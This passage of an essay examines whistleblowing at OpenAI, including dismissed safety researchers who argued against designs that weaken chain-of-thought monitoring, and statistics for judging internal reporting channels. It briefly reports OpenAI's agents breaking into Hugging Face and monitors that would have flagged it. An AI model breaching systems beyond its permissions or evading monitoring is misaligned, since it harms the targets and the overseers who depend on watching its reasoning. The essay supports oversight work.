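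The Journal reported that OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, and that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. She called the accusation absolutely false. Outsiders can't test the accusation, and they don't know whether she used the formal channel or only argued against the product as part of her job.

Even if OpenAI's account is completely right, it doesn't answer her objection, because her behaviour towards a colleague has no bearing on whether the safeguards would stop people from making abusive material. A lab that investigates or dismisses someone who has raised a safety concern should hand the concern to somebody else the same day. OpenAI may have done so here, but its published policy doesn't require it.

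### The warnings about monitoring

Two OpenAI employees emailed executives about poor monitoring months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter in which 20 House Democrats complain that they learned of these emails from the press. One of them, Greg Casar of Texas, had already written to OpenAI about the attack, and the company's 31 August reply didn't mention the employees' warnings.

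On 29 October, OpenAI announced a result that bears on whether the employees were right. It said that when it replayed the events leading up to the breach, its new monitoring systems flagged the problem more than 30 hours ahead. The replay probably overstates how well the monitoring would have worked at the time, because engineers who build a monitor after an attack know what to look for. Still, 30 hours is a lot of warning, and the result suggests that better monitoring could have stopped the attack.

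This is the clearest of the five cases because events tested the concern. Taking it seriously would also have required unusually little work. The executives had to choose between monitoring the tests properly and keeping to the release date, and someone outside the launch team could have reviewed that choice in a few days.

### The three researchers dismissed in October 2026

Korbak, Balesni and Wang all worked on safety and alignment at OpenAI. Their main concern was chain-of-thought monitoring. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers or acts, and people or software can check those steps for signs that the model is planning something harmful. This works only if the model writes down enough of its reasoning. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* explains that OpenAI recently changed its models' design so they can think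 for longer before producing each piece of the chain. The change seems to make the models more capable, but it may leave less for a monitor to read.

#### What they raised, and with whom

The researchers used ordinary discussion, as OpenAI's policy recommends. Balesni posted a link to a proposal against such designs by Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. He posted it in a Slack channel of about two dozen staff, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Hindustan Times reports that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

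Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for METR, also argued inside the company that METR wouldn't get enough access. METR is the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation. Mia Glaese, who oversees safety research, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Wang was best known for the idea of "pacing", or slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up, and 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for it.

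None of the three describes filing a report with Compliance or through the Integrity Line. Outsiders can therefore learn more from their case about how OpenAI treats open disagreement than about how its formal channel works. A formal report would at least have given them a dated record of what they raised and who received it.

#### The leak inquiry

On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made the model more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report confused. OpenAI began looking for the source, and its security investigators interviewed several employees, including these three.

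The investigators suspected Greenblatt of passing information to the press, according to Balesni, and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of the chats had disappearing messages turned on. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

Nobody disputes that Korbak and Balesni talked to Greenblatt. METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the logs of the attack, so Korbak dealt with him as part of the job, and Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt. OpenAI disagrees with Korbak and Balesni about what information was shared and whether they could use Signal. OpenAI says it had not approved the app, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The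 Information.

The disappearing messages hurt both sides. They may have deleted evidence that the researchers broke a rule, or evidence that they didn't.

#### Three people, different reasons

OpenAI gave the public one explanation for all three dismissals, but the researchers say they heard different ones. In a post in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026), Korbak wrote that the company told him only verbally, without dates or details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings about monitoring. Balesni says he heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

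Wang's case was about an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she says she asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. IT didn't remove it. The executive's messages appeared alongside her own, and in September she opened a sensitive one by mistake and told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself. That could mean it objected to something Wang did with an email, but OpenAI hasn't said what.

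#### The letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three published their letter to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the Mission Advisory Council. They chose these bodies because each oversees safety at OpenAI. They denied being the source for The Information's story and pointed out that it had damaged their attempt to get several companies to agree on limits. They also mentioned a rumour that they had shared a board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never accused them of doing.

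Most of the letter is about what OpenAI should do next. Korbak and colleagues asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to stop making its models harder to monitor, and to support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety groups. They also wanted written rules for working with those groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

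This last request is the most practical. If OpenAI had published a rule such as "use only company Slack with METR", the researchers could have followed it, and the company could have pointed to any breach. The researchers say OpenAI was still writing its policies during the Hugging Face inquiry.

OpenAI had first commented on 1 October, when a spokesperson said its investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. Its longer reply came the day after the letter, in a note from unnamed research leaders. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the note, in which they allege a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" without describing it. They added, "We have not and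 do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns." They said they generally keep employment matters private and did not want a public exchange.

According to KJZZ, OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI also agreed with the letter's recommendations.

#### Why did OpenAI dismiss them?

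The public record does not establish the reason. OpenAI hasn't published its findings, the researchers say they have nothing in writing, and no court or regulator has examined the evidence in public.

Some facts favour OpenAI. The inquiry began with a real leak, and the company questioned other people too. OpenAI doesn't seem to have fired people for criticism alone, since 394 employees signed the pacing petition. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports that Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. A company that has promised confidentiality about personnel matters also can't easily defend itself in public, even when it is right.

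Other facts favour the researchers. OpenAI dismissed three of its most prominent safety advocates at the same time, soon after two of them had pressed for limits on new designs or more access for outsiders. The reasons it gave them in private were brief and didn't match. Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated would have strong incentives not to admit it, so OpenAI's denial is to be expected either way.

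The two explanations can also both be true. OpenAI may have found real violations and punished them more harshly because the people responsible were a nuisance. The best test would be how it treated others who did the same thing. If ten employees had used disappearing messages with outside researchers, dismissing only the three critics would point to retaliation, while dismissing all ten would make OpenAI's account look much stronger. The company probably has this information and could give it to an independent reviewer without naming anyone.

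#### Who has answered since

The SSC has not publicly replied to the letter. It may have replied privately or asked OpenAI's management for the investigation file, which the Foundation's right to information would probably allow. A short public statement that the committee had seen the evidence would have shown staff that someone above management was checking.

Lawmakers responded faster. In the letter of 29 October that Constantin describes, Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. The deadline was 13 November, and no reply has become public. The signatories were in the minority and couldn't compel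 a reply, but House committees could issue subpoenas when Democrats take over the chamber in January 2027. No lawsuit by the three has become public.

OpenAI acted on the letter's first recommendation, at least in part. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to look for signs that models might secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

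The three researchers consider this a retreat from Altman's September promise of employee-like access. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, shares their view, though he welcomes the agreements. He notes that the assessors can't read OpenAI's Slack and that none of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The new arrangements give staff clearer limits, as the letter had asked, but the limits are much stricter than the researchers wanted.

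Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He has an obvious interest in the dispute, and frightened employees are unlikely to confirm his account on the record. Comparing how many concerns OpenAI's staff raised before and after 1 October would be a better test.

### How many reports do the labs receive?

No major lab appears to have published how many safety reports it receives, so outsiders can't make that comparison. Anthropic updates its board every quarter on noncompliance reports but hasn't disclosed how many there are. In October 2024 it admitted some lapses, such as finishing a set of evaluations three days late, but it found these in its own review, so they don't show whether any employee had used the channel.

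Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked Altman in August 2024 how employees were using OpenAI's hotline and how the company followed up on reports, according to CapEdge. More than two years later, the public has no figures. The labs covered by SB 53 should have them, because they must share covered employees' reports with their officers and directors every quarter.

The available ratings measure companies' transparency, not what happened when staff raised concerns. AIWI distinguishes two levels of transparency. A company reaches the first by publishing its whistleblowing policy, and the second by also publishing evidence of how well the system works, such as the number of reports and what happened to the people who made them. OpenAI has reached the first level. Anthropic has reached it only for its noncompliance channel, and neither company has reached the second.

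The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 governance grades also rest largely on what companies publish or say about themselves. Anthropic received a B and OpenAI a C, although OpenAI has published a much broader reporting policy, so a better grade doesn't mean a better channel. A lab could keep its grade even if every employee who used its channel lost their job, as long as nobody outside the lab found out.

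### What the US figures on retaliation measure

AIWI's figure that insiders had first reported internally in 75% of successful SEC cases comes from the SEC whistleblower office's annual report to Congress for the 2021 financial year. It covers a small and unusual group, those among the year's 108 award recipients who had worked inside the company concerned. It also includes people who had not reported the problem themselves but understood that a supervisor or the compliance staff already knew, so the share who used an internal channel was probably lower.

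The SEC doesn't publish a matching figure for retaliation. It reports the enforcement cases it brings against employers, but these don't measure how many whistleblowers were punished, because many never complain to the SEC about retaliation and it pursues only some of the complaints it receives.

The best-known American retaliation rate comes from a survey by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a nonprofit whose members include many companies' compliance departments. In 2020, 79% of US employees who said they had reported misconduct also said they had suffered retaliation, compared with 44% in its 2017 survey. These figures are self-reported, and some employees may have blamed their report for a bad review they would have received anyway. Retaliation is also unlikely to have almost doubled in three years, so part of the rise may come from how the survey was done. Even a 44% rate would give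 a researcher good reason to hesitate before reporting a concern.

Neither source covers AI labs specifically. In the five OpenAI cases, five of the researchers and executives involved lost their jobs after raising concerns internally. Employees who raise a concern and keep their job rarely make the news, so these cases don't show how many people raised concerns in total, and calculating a retaliation rate requires that number.

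### Are more reports a good sign?

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, compares how heavily each company's employees used its internal hotline with the fines and lawsuits the company later faced. Stubben and Welch used confidential records from NAVEX of more than a million hotline reports from over 900 US public companies, and adjusted for other differences between companies.

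Companies whose staff used the hotline more had fewer legal problems. In a 2018 summary for Harvard Business Review, the researchers reported that a one-standard-deviation increase in use, roughly the gap between an average company and one in the top sixth, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less money paid in settlements over three years.

The obvious explanation is that managers who hear about problems early can fix them before anyone sues. Another, which the study can't rule out, is that well-run companies have both more trusting employees and fewer lawsuits. If that is the whole explanation, a badly run company couldn't reduce its lawsuits just by getting people to call the hotline. Under either explanation, the result counts against treating a high number of reports as a sign of a bad company.

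The result may not carry over to technical safety concerns. Most hotline reports are about ordinary workplace problems, and a lawsuit is a reasonable sign that a company handled one of those badly. Lawsuits would be a poor way to count mishandled safety concerns, because if a lab ignores a weak intrusion test, nothing may happen for years, or the first sign may be an attack.

### Reading a low count

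The median organisation in NAVEX's data received 1.57 reports per 100 employees in 2024. At that rate, a lab with 5,000 staff would get about 79 a year, and most would probably be about pay, managers and colleagues. If only two were about model safety, an outsider couldn't tell whether the lab's tests were good, whether staff had resolved their concerns in ordinary discussion, or whether they were afraid to report them.

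Suppose two labs each receive 15 technical safety reports in a year. Staff at the first reported 75% of their 20 serious concerns, while staff at the second reported 25% of their 60. Managers therefore did not hear about five concerns at the first lab and 45 at the second.

A reviewer could tell these labs apart by looking for concerns another way, such as through confidential interviews. Suppose the reviewer finds 12 serious concerns at each lab. At the first, staff had already reported nine of them through the channel, so the channel seems to catch about three-quarters of concerns, and 15 reports suggest a total of about 20. At the second, staff had reported only three, so the channel seems to catch about a quarter, and 15 reports suggest a total of about 60.

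Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. The method assumes that reporting a concern doesn't make someone more likely to mention it in an interview. If people who talk freely tend to do both, the overlap will be too large and the reviewer will underestimate how much the channel misses. The estimate is also rough because it rests on only three matches, but it would still be far more informative than the number 15.

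Other measures could help too:

| Measure | Few problems | Little trust |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who say in an anonymous survey that they kept a serious concern to themselves | Few | Many |
| Incidents that an employee had seen coming but not reported | Few | Many |
| Share of reporters who hide their names | Lower | Higher |
| Concerns that reach regulators or the press without an internal report | Few | More |
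| Later pay, promotion and departures of known reporters | Similar to colleagues' | Often worse |

The survey is probably the best place to start because it reaches people who never used the channel. An outside firm should run it, since staff who distrust the company won't trust its questionnaire. The incident reviews are harder for a lab to manipulate. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, investigators could ask everyone involved whether they had expected something similar, whom they had told, and, if they had told nobody, what had stopped them.

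Retaliation is harder to measure at a single lab because so few people report concerns. If eight people reported safety concerns and none faced retaliation, the true retaliation rate could still plausibly be as high as 31%, by the same standard as for the ten failed attempts. With 30 people and no retaliation, the upper limit would fall to about 9.5%. Several labs could give their figures to one independent body, which could combine them and publish a rate without exposing any individual.

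A sudden change is often easier to interpret than a low number. Suppose a lab's staff normally raise about ten safety concerns a month, but raise only four in the month after a controversial dismissal. Chance would produce a month with four or fewer about 3% of the time. The lab's models are unlikely to have become much safer in four weeks, so fear would be a more likely explanation, unless staff had been busy with a launch or had started taking their concerns elsewhere. It would take OpenAI an afternoon to check its own October 2026 records for such a drop.
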